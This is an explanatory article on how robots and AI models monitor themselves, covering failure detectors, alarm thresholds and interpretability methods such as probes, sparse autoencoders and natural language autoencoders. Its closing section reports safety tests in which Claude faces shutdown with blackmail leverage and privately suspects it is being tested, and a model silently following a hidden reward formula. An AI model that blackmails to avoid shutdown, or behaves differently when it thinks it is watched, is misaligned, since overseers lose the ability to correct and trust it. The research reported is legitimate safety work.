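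The loop itself could get stuck, so Anderson and Perlis run it on what they call active logic, in which every step of reasoning takes one tick of a clock and the current time is one of the program's beliefs. If a repair makes no progress for long enough, the delay counts as a new anomaly, and the program has to abandon the repair, postpone it or seek help.

They tested the loop on a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The learner moved around an eight-by-eight grid with rewards in two opposite corners. After 10,000 moves, they abruptly changed the value of the rewards. One version of the loop relearned the whole policy after three violated expectations, and it beat the ordinary learner when the change was large. A more selective version, which could also ignore an anomaly or make a small adjustment, did best overall but underperformed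 when the change was medium-sized.

The grid learner monitored itself but did not report its findings. Anderson and Perlis also describe ALFRED, a dialogue system that takes orders for moving trains. When a user asked an earlier system to "send the Metro to Boston", it replied only that it couldn't process the request. ALFRED replies that it doesn't know the word "Metro" and asks what it means. Once the user explains that it is another name for the Metroliner, ALFRED carries out the order. ALFRED's report is true, concerns its own knowledge, and comes early enough for the user to supply what it needs to complete the task.

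### Monitoring inside a robot's components

In a physical robot, a fault may be in a component that the reasoning program doesn't normally inspect. *Crossing Boundaries* (Krause, Schermerhorn and Scheutz, 2012) describes a robot that has to drive somewhere and take a photograph. If only the goal-handling program monitors itself, the robot won't discover that its camera is broken until it arrives, but if the camera's software can report the fault to that program, the robot can find out before it leaves.

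They added such connections to DIARC, a robot architecture that combines language, planning and perception. The system monitors itself at three levels: inside individual components, in the infrastructure that distributes work between computers, and in the goal manager, which tracks the robot's progress. In their test, a robot had to drive down a corridor and find the door marked "Research Lab" among three doors with signs in the same shade of blue. The robot had one detector that needed little computation and looked for blue patches, and another that needed more and compared the details of each sign with stored examples.

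| Detector used | Result | Average processor use |
|---|---|---|
| Blue patches only | Stopped at the first door, which was wrong | 7% |
| Detailed comparison only | Drove past the right door | 30% |
| Switching between the two | Found the right door | 18% |

The switching version normally ran the detector that needed less computation. When that detector found a blue patch, the vision component started the more computationally demanding one and sent the goal manager a request to pause the robot, because the changeover took time. The goal manager could reject the request if another goal was more important. At the wrong doors, the more demanding detector found no match, and the component switched back after ten seconds.

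Self-monitoring helped performance here, but the evidence is weak. Krause and colleagues describe one typical run for each set-up and give no success rates. They also point out that the detector that needed more computation could have succeeded alone if the robot had driven more slowly. They name the hand-written switching rules as a limitation. For a video, they made the robot announce each switch aloud. Because each switch was an explicit event in the software, the robot could report it accurately.

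### Self-assessment before, during and after a task

In *Can You Do This?*, Frasca, Krause and colleagues (2020) extended DIARC so that people could question a robot about its abilities. They demonstrated it on a Nao, a small humanoid robot that knew a seven-step dance. The stored description of the dance listed its steps, the conditions it required and a success probability that the experimenters had set in advance at 0.9.

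Before the dance, the robot said that it knew how to dance, listed the steps and gave its chance of success as 0.9. If the dance had been new, the program would have multiplied the success probabilities of the steps, assuming 0.5 for any basic movement it had never tried. After the dance, the robot gave the probability as 0.91667, which is what one would get by treating the original 0.9 as the average of five earlier attempts and adding one success.

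During the dance, the robot reported its progress but not how likely it was to succeed. The instructor paused it because the movements were too quick to discuss as they happened. The robot then correctly reported that it was looking right, had just looked left and would look forward next. It found these answers in a stored tree of its goals and actions, which records the status of each step.

If the instructor had asked for the probability at that point, the program would still have produced 0.9, because it didn't yet account for completed steps. If all seven steps were equally risky, the chance of finishing the remaining four would have been about 0.94. Frasca and colleagues say the program already has the information to make this correction.

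They consider it more serious that the program records success but not the circumstances, so it would give the same estimate for picking up an object from a bare table as from a cluttered one. Learned failure predictors are meant to solve this by basing the estimate on the current scene.

### Designing a robot around its explanations

Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose designing robots to explain themselves from the start, rather than adding explanation as an extra feature, as engineers have done with many robots. In their architecture, a BDI agent makes the high-level decisions and a separate Explainer answers questions about them. All the robot's information passes through these two components. Other components may communicate directly to avoid bottlenecks, but they must send the same information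 to these two at the same time.

In one example, a wheeled rover measures radiation in a store of nuclear waste drums. On the way to waypoint B, it detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. If the operator asks why, the Explainer can retrieve the sensor reading, the belief that there was an obstacle and the rule against collisions. It can also show a picture of the supposed obstacle for the operator to check.

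An inspector might also ask, "Why can't you go to waypoint X?" The rover hasn't tried to go there, so the trace contains no answer. The Explainer has the agent reason through the instruction without moving the rover, and reports which condition blocks the move, such as a minimum distance from the drums. This dry run provides another item on McCarthy's list, knowledge of what the robot can currently achieve. It also lets an inspector test a safety rule without putting a robot near a drum.

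Explicit plans also let engineers use mathematical tools to check the agent's decisions against formal requirements. One such tool, for the BDI language Gwendolen, checks the same program that will control the robot. The check happens beforehand, so it doesn't slow the robot down. The architecture as a whole is still a proposal, and Luckcuck and colleagues left building it to future work.

### What the records leave out

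The main objection to these systems is that they can explain only what somebody wrote down or arranged to record. The rover can report that it believed there was an obstacle. But if a neural network produced that belief from a camera image, the rover has no recorded reason to look up. The self-driving car that mistakes a shadow for a child would have the same problem.

BDI programmers can write reactive behaviour as plans with no explicit goal, so a robot that swerves under such a plan would have no recorded goal to cite when explaining why. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* argues that there is always some task behind a reaction, and proposes putting the reaction inside the plan for that task. The robot could then name the task in its explanation, if the programmer had identified it correctly.

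*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) reviews explanation in robots and observes that hand-written models are hard to make complete, while the reasons inside learned black-box models are inaccessible. Hybrid designs try to combine the two kinds of model. Luckcuck and colleagues confine neural networks to narrow tasks such as classifying images, and store the raw sensor data alongside the resulting beliefs. If a network mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, an operator can see the error in the stored data, but the robot can't explain why the network made it.

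Other designs learn the human-readable part of the system. Marfil and colleagues describe work by Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, who learned a network of causes and effects from simulated tasks and transferred it to real robots. The robot explains a failure by comparing it with the most similar situation in which it would have succeeded. Programmers don't have to write every causal link by hand, but the robot can name only causes that the network represents.

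Gjærum and colleagues pair a black-box controller with a simpler model called a linear model tree. The tree finds a similar situation in which the controller would have acted differently, and is fast enough for live use. Marfil and colleagues note that because its explanations consist of sensor states and control actions, they suit low-level controllers. The tree only imitates the controller, so where the two disagree, its explanation may be plausible but wrong.

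A supervising program can also catch a closed module's mistakes without explaining them. Bustos and colleagues, also in the review, give a robot an internal simulator and compare the simulated scene with the one the robot perceives. If the two don't match, the system searches for the cause. Anderson and Perlis applied their loop to a neural network that steered a robot. The monitor recorded collisions and their circumstances, then used the records to retrain the network or restart it with different weights. The robot learned to navigate faster and behaved better during training, although the monitor never read the network's activations.

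## Robots that estimate their own competence

Frasca and colleagues gave their dancing robot its first estimate of success. To decide whether to carry on alone, a robot needs an estimate that changes with the scene and with its progress. This competence estimate is a narrow form of introspection, because it covers only how likely the robot is to fail at its current task. But it supports autonomy directly, since the robot can respond to it by slowing down, trying something else or calling a person.

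Suppose a failure costs the robot's owner $100 and asking for help costs $5. If the robot carries on with a failure probability of p, the expected cost is 100p dollars. If it asks, and help always works, the cost is $5, so it should ask when p exceeds 5%. If help prevented only 80% of failures, the expected cost of asking would be 5 + 20p dollars, and the threshold would rise to 6.25%. In both cases, a robot that is 90% sure of success should ask. The rule depends on p being accurate, since a robot that estimates 3% when the true figure is 10% will carry on when it should have asked.

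### Introspective perception

Some robots have a second model that learns from their vision software's errors and predicts when that software will be wrong. In *Introspective Perception* (2016), Daftry, Zeng and colleagues built one for a small drone that flew through dense forest using a single forward-facing camera. The drone's vision software estimated distances to objects, and its planner used those estimates to judge which of 78 possible five-metre paths were clear.

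To create training examples, the researchers also recorded the flights with a stereo camera, which measures depth more reliably. They treated the stereo assessment of each path as correct, and scored each image by the fraction of paths for which the single-camera assessment matched it. A neural network then learned to predict from recent images how unreliable the vision software would be, on a scale from 0 to 1. When this score was above 0.5, the drone abandoned its plan and moved up, down or sideways until the score improved. It avoided turning because sudden rotation can cause errors in such software.

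Daftry and colleagues call this introspection, but their second model receives only the camera images, not the state of the vision software. They consider this an advantage because the same method works with any vision system. By the working definition, however, the second model is an outside monitor that has learned the software's usual mistakes. If an engineer replaced the vision software with a better version, the monitor would give the same warnings until somebody retrained it.

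Learning to predict crashes directly is difficult because crashes are rare. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) therefore uses one model to predict perception errors, which are common, and another to estimate how often those errors lead to a navigation failure. If a scene has a 20% chance of producing a depth error, and 10% of those errors cause a failure, depth errors add 2 percentage points to the route's risk of failure. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) reports that introspective perception reduces failures caused by perception errors and needs much less computation than methods that estimate a deep network's uncertainty.

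### Execution monitoring

Execution monitoring checks whether a task is progressing as it should. A simple monitor counts the steps since a robot's hand last moved more than a centimetre, and raises an alarm when the count gets too high. A similar monitor would have flagged the driverless vehicle that kept trying to drive through a fence, but this kind of monitor can't choose a response.

Svegliato, Wray and colleagues (2019), in *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery*, built a self-driving system that chooses between a main decision process and four exception handlers. The main process plans a route on the assumption that nothing is blocking the road. Three of the handlers deal with obstacles that stay put, obstacles that stop and go (such as a garbage truck), and obstacles that move unpredictably (such as an animal). The fourth gives control to the driver.

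The running process sends back signals, such as whether something is blocking the road and whether it is moving. The system uses them to update its belief, a set of probabilities for "no obstacle" and for each type of obstacle. If "no obstacle" is likely enough, it continues along the route. Otherwise, it runs the handler that suits its belief. If it is unsure, it can wait or edge forward to learn more. Keeping the processes separate also saves computation. A single model covering 30 intersections and three obstacle problems of 40 states each would have 30 × 40 × 40 × 40 states, or nearly two million, which was too many for the solvers of the time.

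Svegliato and colleagues tested the system in simulation on a route with twelve obstacles: three of each type and three that only the driver could handle. They counted a collision or an endless wait as an incident.

| Handlers available | Incidents | Share of time driving itself | Handovers to driver | Route time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | – | – | – |
| Driver only | 0 | 51.4% | 12 | 750 s |
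| Driver, stationary obstacles | 0 | 60.3% | 9 | 700 s |
| Driver, stationary and stop-and-go obstacles | 0 | 72.0% | 6 | 650 s |
| Driver and all three obstacle types | 0 | 84.3% | 3 | 600 s |

A prototype car running the complete system also coped with a parked car, a slow-moving car and an unpredictable pedestrian on a real road. Most of the gain in the table came from giving the car more ways to respond, because when it noticed an obstacle it had no handler for, it could only hand over control.

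Since the belief has named categories, such a car could truthfully tell a passenger that it is waiting because the truck ahead keeps stopping. But it can name only the categories its designers listed. Svegliato and colleagues prove that the car can handle every obstacle it can detect and identify, so the proof doesn't cover a car that mistakes a shadow for a child.

### Failure signals inside vision-language-action models

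A vision-language-action model's activations may contain signs that it is failing at a task. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) recorded the final-layer activations of three such models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, as they attempted tasks, and labelled each run a success or a failure. It then trained a small network to compute a failure score from the activations at every step. The network adds less than a millisecond to each step.

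For the physical test, π0-FAST controlled a Franka robot arm on 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth. Gu and colleagues collected 30 successes and 30 failures per task, trained the detector on ten tasks and held back three. They measured how often a failed run scored higher than a successful one, which would be 50% by chance. The best version of the detector achieved 86.8% on familiar tasks but only 64.2% on unseen ones. In simulation, the same version averaged 81.4% on familiar tasks and 78.0% on unseen ones. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. At 64.2%, the detector ranks more than a third of such pairs wrongly, which is a weak basis for letting a robot work alone on a new task.

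With π0-FAST on one simulated benchmark, the detector needed only the first step to flag 40% of the runs that later failed. The robot had hardly moved by then, so these warnings probably reflected a hard task or an awkward starting position. They are useful for deciding whether to begin, but they aren't evidence that the detector had picked up a mistake.

Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, identify a flaw in this training method, which labels every step of a failed run as a failure, even the early steps in which the robot is doing well. They first trained a detector on easily measured signs of trouble, such as frozen or erratic movements. They then marked exactly when things went wrong in the few runs about which the detector was least certain. On unseen simulated tasks, their best detector separated failing steps from normal ones better than Gu and colleagues' detector with π0 (90.5%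 against 76.6%) and π0-FAST (85.8% against 81.9%), but slightly worse with OpenVLA (66.5% against 67.7%).

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, removed everything after a failure began from the training data, so that their detector would learn what leads up to one. They counted only alarms that came no later than the failure. Averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, the detector caught 47.6% of a real robot's failures in time on familiar tasks and 25.8% on unseen ones. Gu and colleagues' detector did only slightly worse in the same test, at 44.5% and 25.1%.

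A monitor that reads a policy's features can detect a failure before it is visible in the scene, but engineers must refit it for each policy (*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, 2026). A monitor that watches the robot from outside can work with many policies. Designers can also combine signals. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if either of two scores crosses its threshold. One score reliably detects many failures, including dangerous behaviour, while the other can respond earlier because it doesn't depend on erratic movement.

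### Setting the alarm threshold

Gu and colleagues turn their score into an alarm using a method called conformal prediction:

1. They take successful runs of familiar tasks that the detector did not train on.
2. They calculate the average failure score at each moment of these runs.
3. They draw a band above the average, wide enough that only a chosen share of successful runs, say 10%, would ever leave it.
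4. During a new run, the alarm goes off the first time the score leaves the band.

This limits false alarms to 10% of successful runs, provided the new runs are statistically interchangeable with the old ones. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which uses the same method, states this condition. New tasks, where a robot most needs a reliable alarm, can violate it. When Gu and colleagues tested their detector on unseen tasks, false alarms exceeded the chosen rate on three of five benchmarks.

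The method also guarantees nothing about missed failures, since a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore set two limits, a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures caught in time. Their procedure returns a threshold only if it finds one that meets both limits. It found none in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated test runs, depending on the limits. In such cases, an engineer would know before deployment that the robot can't monitor itself well enough. Where the procedure did return a threshold, the false-alarm limit held on unseen tasks in 40% to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for the usual methods.

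Some designers simply choose a threshold. The robot in *HELM* (2026) acts if its predicted probability of failure is 0.65 or less, and otherwise starts a recovery. By the calculation at the start of this section, 0.65 would be the right threshold if a recovery were 65% as bad as a failure. The threshold should be much lower if the robot can recover easily or could break something expensive.

### Whether the warning comes in time

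Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, measured warning time against a point of no return. They ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten simulated tasks, and it succeeded in about half the runs. By restarting failed runs from saved states, they estimated when the chance of recovery fell to 10% or less and stayed there. A simple predictor that read the model's activations gave these results on runs it had not trained on:

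| Alarm threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

A run could last up to 520 steps, so even 70 steps is substantial warning. But none of these thresholds would suit a robot working unattended. The lowest interrupts most of the runs that would have succeeded, and the highest fails to catch two-thirds of failures in time.

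The point of no return also depends on what the robot can do. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) restarted simulated runs from saved states 128,340 times, with the robot either carrying on or following a scripted recovery in which it paused, backed away and tried again. In one set of 66 failures, only 14 contained a moment from which carrying on would probably have worked. Adding the scripted recovery raised this to 34, though the same script made success less likely in other conditions. *Body and Soul* (2026) cites work by Soddy and colleagues, who predicted a model's failures early but found that none of four interventions reliably helped. In demonstrations by Podolinsky and colleagues, the robot paused at an alarm and then completed the task after a nudge towards the right place, but they did not measure how often this works.

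### When most alarms are false

Suppose that 2% of a robot's actions fail, and that its detector catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of successes. In 1,000 actions, 20 will fail and the detector will flag 18 of them. It will also flag 49 of the 980 successes. Only 18 of its 67 alarms are real, or about 27%:

(0.02 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

If 20% of actions failed, 82% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The same detector's alarms therefore become less trustworthy as the robot improves, so benchmark results look better than what a good robot's owner would experience. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that at least 58% to 71% of their detector's alarms are real, but at the false-alarm limits they used, that is possible only if more than a tenth of runs fail.

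An alarm that is usually false can still be worth acting on. With the earlier costs, responding to all 67 alarms costs 335 and the two missed failures cost 200, for a total of 535. Without a detector, the 20 failures would cost 2,000, and asking for help before every action would cost 5,000. Using the detector would cost less than having none until it raised false alarms on about 35% of successful actions.

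The result changes completely when the response is expensive. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the value of stopping a failing run and starting again. The break-even false-alarm rate is:

(failed runs ÷ successful runs) × (average saving per failed run ÷ extra cost per false alarm)

In their simulations, failing runs ran out of time, so stopping one early saved only the remaining time, while a false alarm threw away a run that would have succeeded. Even a detector that caught every failure immediately would be better than never intervening only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. A monitor that tracked the robot's progress, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%, was worse than never intervening. The limit on false alarms would be looser for a robot whose failures break things, since this model counts only time and restarts.

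### Learning a model of one's own body

A robot can also misjudge its competence because its body has changed. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that learned a simulation of itself and used it to recover from damage. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) describes their method. The robot starts with 16 candidate models based on its undamaged body, and uses each to predict how the body would tilt after each of 36 actions. It performs an action for which the predictions differ, compares them with what happens, and revises the models. Once it has a good model, it searches in simulation for new ways of walking and tries the best one on its real body.

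Rehearsing in simulation spares a damaged robot many falls, but only half of the runs produced a correct self-model. An external camera measured the body's orientation with less noise than the robot's own sensors would have. Gaits that work in simulation often work less well on a real robot.

Later self-models represent the body's shape in three dimensions. The robot in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) compares the body its model predicts with the body it observes. A prediction error much larger than when the robot was intact indicates damage. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023), researchers bent part of a robot arm to simulate damage. The arm's self-model could detect the abnormality, and the researchers retrained it on 10 to 10,000 new samples to test how well it could learn the new shape.

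A damaged robot can instead adjust its movements directly, without working out what has happened to its body. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) explains that this often depends on the damaged robot still behaving much like the simulation of the intact one. Self-models can cope with larger changes and show where the damage is, and ordinary planning software can use the updated model. However, self-models don't explain decisions. For example, a car could have a perfect model of its brakes and still be unable to explain why it used them.

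### From an alarm to a reason

Most failure detectors produce a single number, which indicates that something is wrong but rarely why. If the braking car's failure score jumped to 0.8, the passenger wouldn't know whether to stay in the car or get out.

Podolinsky and colleagues added an output that classifies failures into ten types, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress. On unseen simulated tasks, its first choice was up to 79% more accurate than always guessing the most common type, but on the real robot the improvement was only 8%. Even a correct classification only describes the problem in the task and doesn't explain what went wrong in the policy.

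Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) tried to find the fault inside the policy in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. When a gripper closes short of a bowl, an onlooker can't tell whether the policy got the bowl's position wrong or chose to close too early. Their system splits the policy's activations into separate features and gives them names such as "gripper near the bowl" and "about to close the gripper". If "about to close the gripper" is active but "gripper near the bowl" isn't, the system reports that the policy chose to close too early. To check that the policy uses these features, they forced some of them on in OpenVLA. The arm moved in the direction given by the feature's name for 12 of 14 motion features.

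A language model then writes a short diagnosis from the record of active features. Between 85% and 89% of its answers about OpenVLA's runs matched that record, but it named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 simulated cases. On a real robot that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, it was right in 3 of 8 cases. Ahmed and colleagues blame the simulation result on a list of concepts that covered too few stages of each task. On the real robot, features for holding the lid sometimes fired briefly when the robot had never grasped it, so the system confused failing to pick up the lid with failing to put it down.

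## Why large learned models are opaque, and how their activations are read

An engineer can print every weight and activation in a neural network, but the printout doesn't show which number means "child in the road", and usually no single number does. This is why Ahmed and colleagues had to find and name features before they could diagnose a robot's failures, and why a car driven by a network can't simply look up why it braked.

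### Numbers without labels

Ahmed and colleagues explain that a robot policy represents far more quantities than any of its layers has activations, so it can't use a separate activation for each quantity. The policy spreads each quantity over several activations, so each activation carries parts of many quantities. Researchers call this superposition.

Suppose a layer has only two activations but has to represent three things that a car might encounter, and training has given each thing a pattern of activations. When several of these things are present, their patterns add up.

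| In the scene | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0 |
| Parked van | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Wet road | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| Van and wet road | −1 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

The first activation responds to all three things, and recognising the van requires both activations. The scheme works well when only one thing is present. With all three present, the activations are the same as for an empty street. Real layers have thousands of activations, and most things are absent from most scenes, so such ambiguity matters much less.

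OpenVLA is opaque even though its weights are public, because researchers still need experiments to find out what its activations represent. Its 7 billion weights make that work longer, but size alone doesn't cause the opacity. Even the two-activation layer would be impossible to interpret without the table. A payroll database may hold billions of numbers and still be readable, because each sits in a labelled column.

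The mixing is not complete. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues examined individual neurons, each of which adds a fixed pattern to a layer's output. They translated each pattern into the words it would make most likely if it reached the end of the model. In the vision-language model underlying the robot policy π0, one neuron's pattern made words for computer mice and keyboards more likely. Neurons whose words shared a theme were about as common after the model had learned to control robots, even though it then output only movements. But the test was lenient, since a neuron passed if 4 of its top 30 words had something in common. A shared theme also doesn't show that the policy uses the neuron for anything.

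### Probes

A probe is the simplest tool for reading activations from outside. To build one for "child in the road", an engineer runs the car's network on thousands of labelled images and records the activations of one layer. A fitting procedure then chooses a weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum is high when there is a child and low when there isn't:

score = (weight 1 × activation 1) + (weight 2 × activation 2) + … + constant

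In the two-activation layer, weights of 1 and 0 would detect pedestrians. The score would be 1 for a pedestrian alone and −0.5 for a van or a wet road alone. Several of the failure detectors in the previous section work in much the same way, but the property they detect is that the run will fail.

Researchers have used probes to find representations of a robot's surroundings and its progress through a task in vision-language-action models, according to *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026). That study also uses probes to test how well parts of a model's internal state predict ten quantities, including the gripper's position and whether it has closed yet.

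A probe is trained to detect only the property its builder chose and labelled, and it may learn to detect something that accompanies that property instead. If every child in the training images stood beside a parked car, a probe for children might have learned to detect parked cars. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the network. A network may represent rain but drive the same way in all weather, and then the explanation "I slowed down because of the rain" would be false even if the probe detected rain perfectly. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

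### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds patterns without labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large stock of patterns, called features:

activations ≈ constant + (strength 1 × pattern 1) + (strength 2 × pattern 2) + …

The stock contains more features than the layer has activations, but only a few should be active at once. Training therefore minimises two things together:

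loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the strengths

The number λ sets the weight of the second term. The two-activation layer shows why this term is necessary. The activations (−0.5, 0.87) match one parked van. They also match two vans, a pedestrian and a wet road, because equal amounts of the three patterns cancel out. Both reconstructions are exact, but the strengths add up to 1 for the single van and 4 for the combination, so the second term is smaller for the single van.

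The features come without names, so a person usually looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and writes down what they have in common. Ahmed and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues did this for OpenVLA and another policy, π0.5. Many features were interpretable, and some could be used to steer the robot, but most were memorised, meaning they responded to a narrow set of scenes or recordings. At most one feature in ten was general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in 200 were.

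Ahmed and colleagues attribute this result to Swann and colleagues' method, which averaged all the activations for a camera frame before fitting the autoencoder and so mixed the image, the instruction and the upcoming movement. Ahmed and colleagues kept these separate and replaced the human judge with a fixed rule. A feature gets a name from a prepared list only if the named concept applies almost every time the feature is active, and the feature is active in enough of the cases where the concept applies. The name must then pass the same test on new recordings. Features that passed stayed accurate on a task the autoencoder had never seen. None of the policy's individual neurons qualified for a name.

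Reading the policy through named features did not make failure detection less accurate. With π0.5, a detector that used these features ranked failures above successes 99.1% of the time, compared with 98.8% for one that used the raw activations, and raised half as many false alarms.

Some quantities, such as a gripper's position in three dimensions, don't fit a single pattern of varying strength. An ordinary sparse autoencoder tends to split such a quantity into separate features for separate regions. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* therefore used features made of three numbers each, trained on about 52 million sets of activations from 45,344 robot recordings. One of these features tracked the gripper's position in space, although the policy received only the robot's joint angles.

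Another feature was active when the robot was recovering from a missed grasp. In recordings of a real robot, it was active at 56 of 81 moments that researchers had labelled as recovery, and at none of 25 moments from successful grasps. A robot that could read this feature could truthfully report many of its missed grasps, though it would overlook almost a third of the recovery moments.

The researchers also used the feature to find the training examples that had taught the robot to recover. They retrained π0.5, ignoring the 1.38% of training data in which the feature indicated a recovery. When an experimenter then closed the gripper too early, the retrained robot took on average more than four times as long to reopen it. The robot still completed all 20 ordinary trials.

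### Changing a movement from the inside

Häon and colleagues changed a real robot's movement by altering neurons in its policy while it ran. They first trained a version of π0 to move a toy penguin into a basket, using 75 demonstrations in which the arm lifted the toy to different heights. None of the instructions mentioned height. They then selected neurons associated with words related to "low" and held their activations at a raised value. Over ten runs, the arm took lower paths than it did without the change. Raising the activations of randomly chosen neurons made little difference, and adding the word "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than changing the selected neurons.

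Neurons for "high" had little effect, perhaps because the robot's normal path was already high. In a second task, "slow" neurons reduced the speed of the movements the policy proposed, but the robot carried out only the unaltered movements, so that result doesn't show a physical change. Häon and colleagues warn that a group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron's meaning can shift between models and tasks.

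The *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* experiments changed which object a robot chose. When the policy received an instruction such as "pick up the apple and put it in the basket", the researchers replaced a few three-number features at the word "apple" with their values for "banana". Over 60 trials with three pairs of objects, the robot always went for the substituted object and put it in the basket 93.3% of the time. With ordinary sparse-autoencoder features, it went for the substituted object in 88.3% of trials and put it in the basket in 75.0%. But when the researchers altered where the policy saw each object, ordinary features carried over better to new scenes.

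This kind of substitution is stronger evidence than forcing a feature to an extreme value, because the policy itself produces the banana values when someone asks for a banana. Ahmed and colleagues forced OpenVLA's movement features to multiples of the highest value seen in training. Their test shows that these features can affect the policy's actions, but the policy may depend on them much less in normal operation.

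If a feature passes such a test, a report based on it is about something that can cause the behaviour, but the report may leave out other causes.

### From activations to sentences

Probes and sparse autoencoders describe activations using a fixed set of properties or features. A language model can instead learn to describe them in ordinary sentences. Anthropic published work on one such model, the activation oracle, in December 2025. An activation oracle receives another model's activations and a question about them, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?", and answers it.

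Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain the main limitation of this approach in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An oracle learns from examples with known answers, so its builders can train it only where they already know what the activations contain. The question can also give the answer away. When the researchers trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10%, and one oracle invented a story about memorable brand names when asked about a request to bypass an electronic lock.

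The natural language autoencoder, which they introduced at Anthropic in May 2026, needs neither questions nor known answers for its main training. It is built around three copies of a language model:

1. The target is the model under study. It stays unchanged, and the researchers record its activations at one layer for one token, a list of thousands of numbers.
2. The verbalizer receives this list in place of one token of a fixed prompt. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
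3. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to work out the original list.

If *h* is the original list and *ĥ* is the reconstruction, training minimises the average squared distance between them:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The reconstructor learns by regression, which adjusts its weights to reduce the reconstruction error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. A penalty keeps its descriptions close to normal language.

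The loss doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers produced increasingly garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, which they ask to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. This initial training makes the text readable, but it also gives the verbalizer the other model's assumptions about how language models think.

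Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (loss ÷ average squared distance from the mean activations)

If always guessing the mean gave an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions had an error of 0.15, the fraction would be 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.50, or 0.7. It is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. The text therefore omits a substantial part of the activations, and the missing part could include the reason for a decision.

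A high score could also mean that the two copies had developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Editing a description to change the output

The reconstructor makes it possible to test a description by changing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the verbalizer's description already mentioned "rabbit" as the likely rhyme. The researchers then:

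1. changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description;
2. ran the original and the edited description through the reconstructor;
3. subtracted the first result from the second; and
4. added a scaled-up version of the difference to the target's activations at the end of the first line.

A strong enough change stopped the model from rhyming with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The change worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were muddled, such as one about a mouse "in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, or may be spread over several tokens.

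In the rhyme experiment, adding activations related to "mouse" might make the word more likely whether or not the model had a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and changed the activations in the same way as before, and the model then gave odd numbers much more often. Neither word was part of the answer, so the change seems to have affected how the model interpreted the formula. However, the model's original behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

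### Suspicions that the model did not write down

Developers test how a model behaves in staged situations, but the results are less informative if the model recognises that they are staged. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and learns a secret it could use to blackmail the engineer. In one run, Claude neither blackmailed the engineer nor wrote anything about a test, but one of the verbalizer's descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

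To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and had a language model check them for signs that Claude suspected a test. They counted a transcript if any of its 50 descriptions showed such signs. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive behaviour while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

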